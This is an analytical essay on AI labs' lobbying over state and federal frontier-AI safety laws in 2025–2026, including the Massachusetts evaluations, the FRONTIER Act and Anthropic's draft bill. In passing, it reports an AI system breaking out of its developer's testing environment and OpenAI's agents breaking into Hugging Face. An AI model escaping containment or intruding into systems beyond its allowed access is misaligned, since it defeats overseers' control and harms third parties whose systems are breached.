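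Anthropic employees gave nearly $10,000 to the House speaker, Ron Mariano, and about $9,000 to Michlewitz in August, during the talks, according to State House News Service's *Anthropic Employees Give Ron Mariano Nearly $10,000* (2026). Beale's *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns* (2026) puts their donations to candidates and political committees in the state at more than $64,000 by late October. The donations came from individuals, not the company, and the donors may have had other reasons to give, but Mariano and Michlewitz were both leaders of the chamber that had left AI out of its bill.

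By early December the negotiators had not agreed. Any bill that has not reached the governor when the legislative term ends on 5 January 2027 will expire. The House majority leader, Michael Moran, did not expect legislators to finish all 13 bills then outstanding (Lisinski 2026, *Lower your expectations*). Michlewitz also said in December that legislators might not finish every bill, while the Senate's budget chair was optimistic (Mendelsohn 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*).

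Even if the economic development bill passes, the AI rules may not survive, because the Senate could trade them for something else it wants. The amendment would also start the audits and evaluations on 1 January 2027 but give the attorney general a year to publish standards for who can be an evaluator, so the first evaluations could take place before those standards exist.

### The charge of regulatory capture

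In October 2025 David Sacks, who was then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture by spreading fear. He blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. The previous month Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, had warned more generally that "knee-jerk" AI regulation could entrench the largest technology companies.

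Anthropic had already answered part of this charge when it endorsed SB 53. It praised the bill for exempting start-ups and smaller companies, which it said were less likely to develop powerful models and should not bear unnecessary burdens. The exemptions are real, though they work in two stages. A company that has never trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations has no duties, which exempts nearly every start-up. One that has trained such a model but earns less than $500 million a year has only light duties. Under the Massachusetts bill of 2025, for example, it would have had to publish basic information about the model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risks.

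A start-up that succeeds will eventually cross the revenue threshold. If full compliance cost $5 million a year, a company with revenue of $500 million would spend 1 percent of it on compliance, while Anthropic, with $47 billion, would spend about 0.01 percent. Peltzman described the same proportionally heavier burden on smaller drug companies. But 1 percent of revenue is unlikely to keep a competitor out of a market in which training a single model can cost more than $100 million. The state laws are therefore a poor way to protect Anthropic from start-ups.

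CSIS's count of the models above the computing threshold might seem to support a different version of the charge, that the California law would bind Anthropic's competitors but not Anthropic. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that only three known models exceeded 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. However, these figures are outside estimates, and Anthropic described itself in its endorsement as one of the developers the bill would govern. It also complained that the threshold might miss some powerful models and asked that regulators be able to update the rules, which a company hiding below the threshold would have little reason to do.

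The charge is stronger if it means only that large labs influenced the laws. CSIS found that the strictest state proposals failed while those resembling the industry's existing practice passed, and that the same few companies advised legislators in several states. This is close to Stigler's view that industries shape their own regulation. But the companies wanted different things, and the Massachusetts proposal, which Anthropic supports most strongly, departs furthest from existing practice.

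Capture in the strict sense, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry, is a more realistic danger for the evaluators than for start-ups. Under the Massachusetts amendment, the attorney general would consult the industry about standards for evaluators and could publish ratings of evaluators based partly on feedback from the developers they examine. The developers would also pay the evaluators unless the state found other funding.

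An evaluator with only a handful of possible customers would have a strong financial reason not to offend any of them. The amendment tries to prevent this by banning payments that depend on results and by requiring evaluators to be financially independent of the developer and disclose their funding. It also requires the attorney general to provide public money or arrange a shared fund, but only if the legislature appropriates money for it.

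## AI labs, federal bills and political money, 2025 and 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both told state lawmakers that they would prefer a federal law. Congress could write a law stricter than any state's, or it could preempt the state laws and put little in their place. A lab that asks for federal regulation might want either, so it is hard to judge the request without knowing which terms the lab supports in Washington.

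### The freeze on state laws

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to preempt state AI laws with almost nothing to replace them. They wrote a ten-year freeze on such laws into President Trump's budget bill. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging the Senate to pass the freeze. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposed the freeze. According to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*, he argued that AI was advancing too fast for a ten-year freeze, which could leave nobody overseeing the technology, and asked for a national transparency standard instead. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze.

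The transparency standard would have required little change from Anthropic, because it already published its safety policies. Amodei's opposition to the freeze is better evidence of what Anthropic wanted, because the freeze would have spared the company from the laws it later endorsed in California and Illinois.

The White House and its allies kept trying to override state AI laws. An executive order told the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws at odds with federal policy by 11 March 2026, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). A week after that deadline, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a 291-page draft called the Trump America AI Act. According to Faegre Drinker's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence and Other Developments*, the draft would have required federal safety evaluations of advanced models and made AI companies liable for defective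 products under federal law. It would also have displaced conflicting state laws, except those that protected children more.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that Congress has seldom preempted state law without a federal replacement. A federal rule is most likely when an industry fears a growing number of state requirements more than any single federal one. The best moment for one comes after conflicting state laws have begun to multiply but before they are entrenched. The United States had roughly reached that point by mid-2026, with laws in force or on the way in several states. We should therefore expect AI companies to have started backing federal rules that year, whatever they believed about safety.

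### Proposals from OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June 2026. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that this was the day after a White House executive order on advanced AI and the same week that Sam Altman met congressional leaders. Trump's advisers had disagreed about the order. According to Transformer, David Sacks wanted little or no regulation, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted stricter controls on the most advanced models, and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, wanted companies to voluntarily show the government new models. The final order was closest to Wiles's position.

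The blueprint proposed what OpenAI called "reverse federalism", in which Congress would copy recent and pending state laws into a national one. Unless Congress copied the strictest state's law, the national law would mostly repeat duties that OpenAI already had in California.

Anthropic went further on 10 June with its Advanced AI Framework. In an essay that month, Amodei wrote that it was time to move beyond transparency, and compared AI models to aeroplanes, which have to pass technical tests before they can fly. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* summarises the framework, which would require developers to publish regular reports on the risks of their models, hire at least one independent evaluator to review them, and secure the models against theft. The government could block a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue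 and rise with each violation. For Anthropic, a fine of 1 percent would have been about $470 million at its May revenue run rate, compared with California's maximum of $1 million.

The framework would also have covered more models than the state laws do. It would have applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, a tenth of California's threshold, if the developer had more than $500 million in AI revenue or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The spending test would have covered start-ups with no sales, which California exempts from its main duties.

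Anthropic wanted Congress to override state law only if it passed a federal law at least as strong as this framework. Even then, Anthropic wanted states to stay free to regulate anything the federal law did not cover.

A year earlier Anthropic had asked only for transparency. Amodei later wrote that Anthropic was the first large AI company to support testing and audits backed by a power to block models, and that nobody had pressed it to do so. Its claim to be first is doubtful, since Altman had proposed a licensing agency in 2023, though only in outline. The claim that nobody pressed it leaves out some pressures. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* notes that Anthropic was preparing to go public, and that Congress was negotiating a deal that would have traded preemption for an online safety law. If Anthropic expected some federal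 law, it had good reason to publish its own terms first.

The FINRA-style body that Demis Hassabis supported would leave more of the rule-writing to the industry.

### The order that took Anthropic's models offline

On 12 June, two days after Anthropic asked for the government to have legal power to block models, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Mythos and Fable, the company's most advanced models. It used export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive goods to other countries. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Set to Meet Trump Officials Over AI Security Concerns* (2026) called the directive unprecedented. Anthropic took both models offline for everyone.

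Duncan (2026) reported in the Washington Post that the department gave no official explanation. A bipartisan group of House members wrote to the administration asking for one and asking whether other AI companies should expect the same treatment. Anthropic could offer the models again from 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare concluded that the United States now had a licensing system in practice, although the executive order had disclaimed one.

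Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) observed that the government could now stop a frontier model, but that nobody had settled who should decide, what evidence should be enough, or how the public would know the decision was justified. The policy researcher Helen Toner told Axios that companies could misuse a model internally, or lose it to a foreign adversary, without releasing it. She suggested assessing each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps every quarter, which is close to what the Massachusetts Senate passed a month later.

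The order gave Anthropic a reason to distrust the power it had just asked for, and the company responded that the government should block models only through a fair and transparent process. Its June framework had already called for safeguards against misuse of that power, so the concern predates the order. It may have come from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which had blacklisted the company as a risk to military supply chains. The two were already in court when Anthropic published the framework.

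### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft of the Great American AI Act in June. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that developers would have had to publish a safety framework, report their tests and serious incidents, and open their practices to licensed outside auditors, but would not have needed government approval to release a model. Penalties could reach $1 million a day, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

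The draft would also have blocked states from regulating AI development for three years, Broadband Breakfast reported. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI, but thought it would do more harm than good unless the preemption was narrowed.

On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four other members introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It would displace state rules only on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks from frontier AI. The preemption clause still targets the California, New York and Illinois laws, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The new bill would also cut the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours and create a public registry of large developers, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*.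 In the week the bill was introduced, one member cited an AI system that had just broken out of its developer's testing environment, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

The duties depend on company size. Revenue and spending are totals for the previous three years, and each tier's duties add to those of the tier above it.

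| Tier | Who is in it | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations | Report on each new model; report safety incidents |
| Large | Also over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; have an outside audit every year |
| Very large | Also over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent | Give a licensed evaluator continuing access |

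The annual audit checks whether a company follows its own framework, as in Illinois. The evaluator has the harder job of judging whether the framework and the company's practices are good enough. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines good enough as reducing the risk of catastrophe until a model's expected benefits outweigh it, given the likelihood and size of each. Two honest evaluators could easily disagree about that. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, likes the arrangement because it keeps detailed technical standards out of the law, where they would soon be out of date.

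An evaluator must show the Commerce Department that it is independent of the AI industry to get a licence. The department must revoke the licence if models the evaluator approved turn out to be inadequately safe, unless the evaluator had identified the failure and recommended a fix that the company ignored. An evaluator that is lenient to please one customer therefore risks losing its licence and all its customers.

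The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. These terms answer most of the questions Axios had raised about the June order. Federal officials could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through this process, although the government could still act on other grounds.

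A company that defied an order could be fined up to $10 million a day for each violation, or $450 million over a 45-day order, and deliberate violations would be crimes. The maximum for other breaches would be $1 million a day. Anthropic's revenue in May was about $129 million a day, so the larger fine would have been about 8 percent of that and the smaller one less than 1 percent.

The bill also has weaknesses. Commerce could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but never lower them, so it could not extend the law to a small model that turned out to be dangerous. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the under secretary in charge, who would therefore depend on the department that issued the June order. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes a related complaint in its title.

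The bill's basic structure follows what the labs were already doing. CSIS found that published safety frameworks had become the common core of state and international rules and were influencing plans for a federal law. Its licensed evaluators and emergency orders go well beyond that.

### Anthropic's October draft

On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Anthropic confirmed it was genuine. A spokesperson said it represented the proposals in the June framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The bill asked for less in several respects than the FRONTIER Act, which had been before the House since July.

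| Subject | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Commerce licenses them and can revoke the licence | They register with Commerce and certify themselves |
| Power to block a model | Commerce issues an order, which the company can challenge | Commerce must persuade a federal court first |
| Harm that justifies blocking | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | The same |
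| Sources of that harm | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons; serious crimes by an unsupervised model; loss of control | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control |
| State laws displaced | Transparency, outside audits and incident reports | The same, and state orders suspending a model because of catastrophic risk |
| Standards for evaluators | Commerce writes and updates them | None |

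*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) collected the objections to Anthropic's draft bill. Bullock predicted that evaluators without licences would compete to offer labs the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The draft barred payments that depended on the result and required evaluators to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, but a lab could still choose an evaluator known for finding no problems.

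The court procedure drew the strongest criticism. Commerce would have to make its own case, separate from anything an evaluator had found, and the judge would decide every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluator. The judge would also have to consider how much an order would hurt the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model in use. He thought the draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than existing law does. The meat packers' allies in 1906 had wanted a milder measure, the right to challenge inspectors in court after they had acted.

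Hashim's objection about timing is the most serious. Anthropic's draft would have displaced state safety laws without giving Commerce the power to update the federal law replacing them, so only Congress could have strengthened it. Anthropic expects AI to change very quickly, and its co-founder Jack Clark had said that AI systems might be able to improve themselves without human help as early as 2027. Hashim did think the draft was better than the FRONTIER Act on security, on models that escape containment, and on AI systems that do AI research.

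Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied within days in a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said that a few congressional offices had asked what the June framework would look like as a bill, and that the draft did not contain everything Anthropic wanted. The company had taken the harm threshold from California law, and he agreed that it was probably time to reconsider it. He promised to revise the preemption clause so that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate whether a lab is able to shut a model down. He conceded less on blocking, saying that the power was substantial and that courts should apply a meaningful standard, though not one so high that nobody could ever use it.

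Mowshowitz answered that a dangerous model has to be taken down first and argued about afterwards, because some mistakes with frontier AI would be permanent. He thought Anthropic feared a government that might enforce rules against it more than one too weak to enforce rules against everyone.

Amodei gave his own account in a December post on X, which 凤凰网 published in Chinese translation in *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026). He admitted that Anthropic should not have written the text as though it were a complete bill, and that the preemption clause was too broad. He said he had not read the draft himself, because he saw it as a small early step and not a serious attempt to pass a law. By contrast, he said he had spent several hours a day for weeks on SB 1047.

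He still defended requiring the government to justify itself in court. He argued that an agency that can block models at will never has to develop a rigorous process and may approve more than it should, while one that has to explain its decisions to a judge tends to be stricter. This is plausible, but it supports the FRONTIER Act about as well as Anthropic's draft, since the secretary would have to defend an order under either. The two differ on whether the model stays in use during the court case. Courts can move quickly, and Mowshowitz notes that American workplace safety law lets officials obtain an emergency order without first notifying the employer. But that helps only if the judge does not have to weigh the developer's losses first.

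Amodei also insisted that Anthropic had always lobbied for exactly what it had published, but the October draft differed from Anthropic's published position. In June Anthropic had said that governments and industry should set standards for evaluators, and the draft contained none. Anthropic's own test was that Congress should preempt state law only with something at least as strong as the June framework, and the draft did not meet it.

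A wish to limit the government's power over Anthropic explains the court procedure better than a wish to raise rivals' costs, because the procedure would have benefited every lab equally. But that wish does not explain everything. Cimino said the draft would not replace export controls, so it would not have protected Anthropic from another order like the one in June. The company also volunteered security duties that the FRONTIER Act did not contain.

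### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November Amodei published a much stricter set of proposals, described in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models. Evaluators would work inside the labs with roughly the same access as employees. A much more capable new model could not help build its successors until a waiting period had passed. The last principle would limit how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

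The government could block both a model's release and its use inside the company through a defined administrative process. The October draft did not include the licensed testers, the embedded evaluators or the waiting period. In the December post, Amodei added that federal law should mainly set a floor under state laws, not a ceiling, which reverses the October draft's approach to preemption.

Amodei wrote that nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves, because a single company that failed to do so could endanger the public. This is the same problem as that of the two labs that both skip testing. Anthropic had already adopted a 14-day waiting period and postponed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. Both measures delayed Anthropic while competitors were free to continue, so it would gain from a law that made them wait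 too.

Amodei also asked for tighter controls on selling chips to China, blocks on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres, and a crackdown on distillation. These measures would hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors and place little burden on Anthropic. Earlier in the year the company had accused Alibaba of distilling its models, and some AI researchers dismissed the complaint as a bid for a government ban on Chinese models that anyone can download. His stated reason for the measures is that slowing American labs would otherwise let China catch up. The theory that firms back regulation to raise rivals' costs explains this part of his programme better than it explains the rest.

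In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, published in the conservative National Review, Terry (2026) wrote that Amodei's proposals had met a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

### OpenAI, the Senate and the unfinished bills

By September a separate bill seemed likelier to pass than the FRONTIER Act. Republican Senators John Thune, the majority leader, and Ted Cruz of Texas were drafting it with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* on 10 September that insiders considered it the only measure with a chance of passing before 2027, and that the senators might introduce it the following week. Cruz said it addressed catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. The FRONTIER Act is broader and also covers cyberattacks and loss of control.

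Other members of Congress wanted much stricter regulation. Senator Bernie Sanders planned a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Representative Ro Khanna called for a new federal agency, certification of new models, and criminal penalties for companies. A lab that feared either proposal had reason to help Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar.

OpenAI urged Congress to act before adjourning. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, wrote that lawmakers should prefer "meaningful action over policy perfection". On 15 September, at a meeting with lawmakers, he supported the part of the FRONTIER Act that would require independent audits. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, OpenAI had never before backed a federal requirement for outsiders to assess developers' work.

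OpenAI's endorsement of the FRONTIER Act was a smaller concession than it sounds. The company had already endorsed the annual audit in Illinois, so a similar federal one would add little to its costs. The act would also stop states from adding new duties on outside audits and evaluations, such as the evaluations every four months that OpenAI was fighting in Massachusetts. CBS reported that OpenAI supported only parts of the bill, so its endorsement does not show whether it would have accepted the licensed evaluators or the emergency orders.

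Its timing fits the Carnegie Endowment's observation about industries that fear state laws more than a federal one. It also came two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Either the fear of state laws or the break-in would be enough to explain the change.

The senators did not introduce their bill as planned. By late October, Newsquawk (2026), citing the newsletter Punchbowl, reported that disagreements with Anthropic had put the agreement on hold. Anthropic might have been holding out for stronger terms, as its public statements suggest, or for the limits on government power that it had put in its own draft. The delay fits both explanations equally well. Either way, three senators, including the majority leader, were apparently unwilling to override one company's objections, even though other labs were also commenting on the draft.

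LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action on the House bill after it was referred to two committees on the day it was introduced. At the end of November, Stanton described federal legislation as largely stalled. Bills that have not passed both houses expire when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them in a Congress that Democrats control.

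A stricter bill could then pass both houses and still not become law. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any AI regulation and that Congress was unlikely to override the veto. If a lab's managers agree with him, they can support a strict bill in 2027 without expecting to have to obey it. McDaniel and Malone suspected Philip Morris of doing this in 2004.

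### Money for and against regulation

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with candidates. Its best-known backers are the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reported in February that the group planned to spend $125 million that year to elect members of Congress who favoured lighter regulation.

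Anthropic gave $20 million that month to Public First, a group backing congressional candidates who wanted safety rules. Leading the Future planned to spend more than six times that amount. Amodei said in his December post that Anthropic had spent much of 2025 and 2026 resisting federal preemption and funding opposition to Leading the Future.

These donations are better evidence than speeches, because a company that wanted only to look responsible would not need to fund election campaigns. They were small relative to Anthropic's revenue, though, which at May's rate exceeded $20 million every four hours. The political risk may have hurt it more. Amodei believes that parts of the government were hostile to Anthropic partly because it had fought for regulation. He also wrote that during the dispute over SB 1047 an investor made a Mafia-style threat to get Anthropic to oppose the bill outright.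 Both accounts come from Amodei, who gave them while defending his company's record.

OpenAI's motives are harder to infer. In September its policy staff were asking Congress for mandatory audits, while its president, Greg Brockman, was a leading donor to a group that wanted lighter regulation. Brockman gave his own money, not the company's, and a person can consistently support one modest federal law and oppose candidates who want many strict ones. But we would also expect this combination from accommodation, since electing friendly legislators makes a harsher rule less likely later.

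Amodei says he read public choice economics, which applies economic reasoning to politics, while working on SB 1047 to find out whether the charge of regulatory capture was fair. He concluded that capture does happen in some industries but that the critics' argument makes almost no sense for AI regulation. He has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and his own account of how state laws pass gives the critics some support. He wrote that SB 1047 was almost certain to be vetoed unless at least one large AI company supported it or stayed neutral, and that the sponsor of SB 53 had to weaken it until a large company other than Anthropic stopped objecting. If he is right, the largest developers have had something close to a collective veto over the rules that bind them.

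## Investments, beliefs and elections as explanations of the labs' positions

Historians have attributed the repeal of the Corn Laws to landowners' new investments, Peel's change of mind and fear of reform. The same explanations could account for the AI labs' positions. The labs' record covers less than four years, but we can date most of their decisions to within a few days, while historians cannot date the private doubts of Peel's followers that precisely.

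### Who owns the labs

If the portfolio explanation is right, the most diversified companies will mind AI rules least. Anthropic and OpenAI sell little except the use of their own models. Google's parent company, Alphabet, earns most of its revenue from advertising, and Meta earns nearly all of its revenue from it. Since February 2026, xAI has belonged to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company.

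On this theory, Google and Meta should have been the most relaxed about AI safety laws and Anthropic the most hostile. Their actual positions were closer to the reverse. Google opposed the Massachusetts evaluations and Meta opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic, which has no other business to fall back on, supported the Massachusetts evaluations. OpenAI's business is about as concentrated as Anthropic's, yet it sided with Google. Only Musk fits the prediction, since most of his wealth was in Tesla and SpaceX when he supported SB 1047.

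The prediction probably fails because lobbying is cheap. Suppose a rule would cost a company $10 million a year, and a $500,000 campaign has a 10 percent chance of stopping it. The expected saving is $1 million in the first year alone, so the campaign is worthwhile whether the company earns $1 billion or $100 billion from its other businesses. Alphabet can leave the work to lobbyists it employs, whereas a country gentleman in 1846 had to spend his own time and reputation defending the Corn Laws, so his railway shares could make him less willing to do it.

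Google's search engine, office software and cloud services now also depend on its models, so a rule that delayed a new model would hurt all of these businesses. Similarly, cheap foreign wheat could hurt a landowner's railway shares if the railway carried British wheat.

Google also owns part of Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) gives the two cloud companies' projected stakes after Anthropic's public offering. Fortune (2026) reported that a contract caps Google's share at 15 percent, and that in April Google committed up to $40 billion more, $10 billion of it immediately. But a stake this size barely changes Google's interest in regulation. If a rule costs each company $10 million, Google loses its own $10 million plus 13.7 percent of Anthropic's loss, or about $11.4 million. If the rule instead moves $100 million of profit from Google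 to Anthropic, Google recovers only $13.7 million through its stake.

In 1846, what MPs' constituents owned seems to have mattered more than what MPs owned themselves. A company's nearest equivalent to constituents is its voting shareholders. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, shows that strategic partners will mostly hold shares without votes. The seven founders will control 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters through a company they own. Anthropic's most diversified owners therefore have almost no formal say in its policy, and the founders, who have the most say, presumably have most of their wealth in Anthropic.

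The founders may care less about that wealth than most owners would. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all of them had pledged to give away 80 percent of it. A founder who keeps a fifth of his fortune personally bears only a fifth of any loss from a rule, although he presumably also cares about the causes that would receive the rest.

OpenAI's ownership is less concentrated. After OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27 percent, and the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that founded the company, held about 26 percent. Employees and other investors owned the rest. Microsoft is far more diversified than OpenAI, but its stake did not keep OpenAI from opposing strict state laws.

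### What Anthropic told investors about regulation

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. About 94 of its roughly 300 pages list risks to the business, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Companies selling shares usually warn that new laws could hurt them, but Anthropic also warned investors about its own campaign for such laws. In passages quoted in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026), the company wrote that the rules it supports would apply to itself and could restrict its products or "slow our growth relative to competitors". It added that its political activity could bring scrutiny and retaliation, which is the subject of *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026).

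Lansing gives these passages weight because the law requires companies to tell investors the truth. But a company runs a much greater legal risk by omitting a danger than by listing one that never occurs. The passages therefore show that Anthropic's lawyers thought its policies might cost money, but not that its managers expected them to.

Anthropic's statements to investors about its plans are better evidence. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the core of the business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. A month later, Amodei proposed a waiting period before a new model could help to build its successors. This would slow the activity on which Anthropic had told investors its future depended.

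Mowshowitz put Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion and its cash at $131 billion. The commitments equal nearly twelve years of revenue at the third quarter's rate of $16.8 billion a quarter. Anthropic needs fast growth to meet them, so a rule that delayed its models would be more dangerous to it than to Google.

The rule would burden each lab much less if all of them had to obey it. Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic was willing to admit embedded evaluators unilaterally but wanted the other limits on the pace of development to cover the whole industry. Anthropic's own 14-day waiting period is modest compared with the limits it wants for everyone.

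The prospectus also contains two selfish reasons for wanting regulation. Anthropic complained that regulators have used its disclosures to justify closer scrutiny of it than of less transparent competitors. A law that made everyone disclose would remove that disadvantage. Anthropic also warned that any safety incident, regardless of fault, could significantly damage its business, so it has reason to want other labs to be careful too.

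### Founders' beliefs and the structures meant to protect them

In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Their companies have since disagreed about most of the important bills. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg did not sign, and his company has been among the most consistent opponents of safety laws. Founders' stated beliefs therefore help distinguish Meta from the other labs, but do not explain why OpenAI and Google opposed rules that Anthropic supported.

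Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent, Nolan reported. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in 2026, so if a strict rule cut that risk from 10 percent to 9, the better chance of survival would be worth nearly $10 billion to its shareholders, far more than any evaluation costs. Even a selfish owner with Amodei's beliefs would support the rule. This makes the ideas explanation harder to test than in Peel's case, because Peel's new beliefs about wages gave landowners no reason to expect higher rents.

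Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows what the company has given up for a principle when no rule was involved. In February 2026 it refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted lawful use of its models, which could have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August a district court largely sided with Anthropic, ruling that the government had retaliated against it, but in September a divided appeals panel upheld the designation. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. It told investors that the dispute could damage its reputation and drive customers away whatever the outcome.

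This is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders will lose money for some of their beliefs. It is weaker evidence about their views on regulation, because a company may want to decide for itself how customers use its models and still dislike having the government decide.

In June, days after filing confidentially to go public, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development if its global peers agreed and the agreement could be enforced. Critics had long accused the company of "doom marketing", or using its warnings as a sales technique, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). Newcomer and Dotan (2026) counter that Anthropic's message on regulation is good marketing because it is sincere. They may well be right, but then the company profits from acting on its beliefs, and we cannot tell from its calls for regulation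 whether it would still make them if they lost it money.

Anthropic and OpenAI both have legal structures that are supposed to keep investors from overriding the mission. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, can elect a majority of the board. Before the prospectus appeared, PitchBook (2026) listed the survival of the Trust and of the founders' control among the open questions. Both survived, although Mowshowitz found that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He thought the Trust looked more like a body for good governance than for AI safety.

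Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) says that Anthropic's public benefit status could lead some investors to discount the stock. Any discount would lower the founders' wealth, so accepting one is some evidence that their beliefs are sincere.

OpenAI's non-profit kept control after the 2025 restructuring, partly because the attorneys general of two states insisted. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes a year and a half of investigation and negotiation, which ended with OpenAI committing to prioritise safety and stay in California. OpenAI accepted these conditions because it needed the attorneys general not to object to its plan. This is accommodation, though the rule OpenAI accepted concerned its charter and not its models.

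One weakness of the arrangement is that most of the Foundation's 11 board members also sit on the company's board. Until September 2026, all but one did. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of the first year, points out that OpenAI had promised to add another independent member within twelve months. It appointed Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, on 9 September, seven weeks after the Hugging Face break-in made headlines. The review calls this a public relations move. The date proves little, because OpenAI had to appoint somebody by late October anyway. The choice of a safety researcher is more telling, but he and the other independent member can easily be outvoted.

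Such a structure failed in November 2023, when OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. Some observers conclude that a frontier lab needs so much money for computing power that investors will never let it put safety ahead of profit. The 2023 episode and Anthropic's mild October draft support this view, but Anthropic's backing of the Massachusetts evaluations does not.

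### Staff who disagree with their employers

The staff who defended Altman had shares whose value depended on the company surviving. But in September 2024, more than a hundred current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI asked Governor Newsom to sign SB 1047. Those at OpenAI and Meta were publicly contradicting their employer. Their shares could also lose value if the law hurt the companies, so their letter is better evidence of belief than a statement from a company's policy team. It does not show how common the belief was, because people chose whether to sign.

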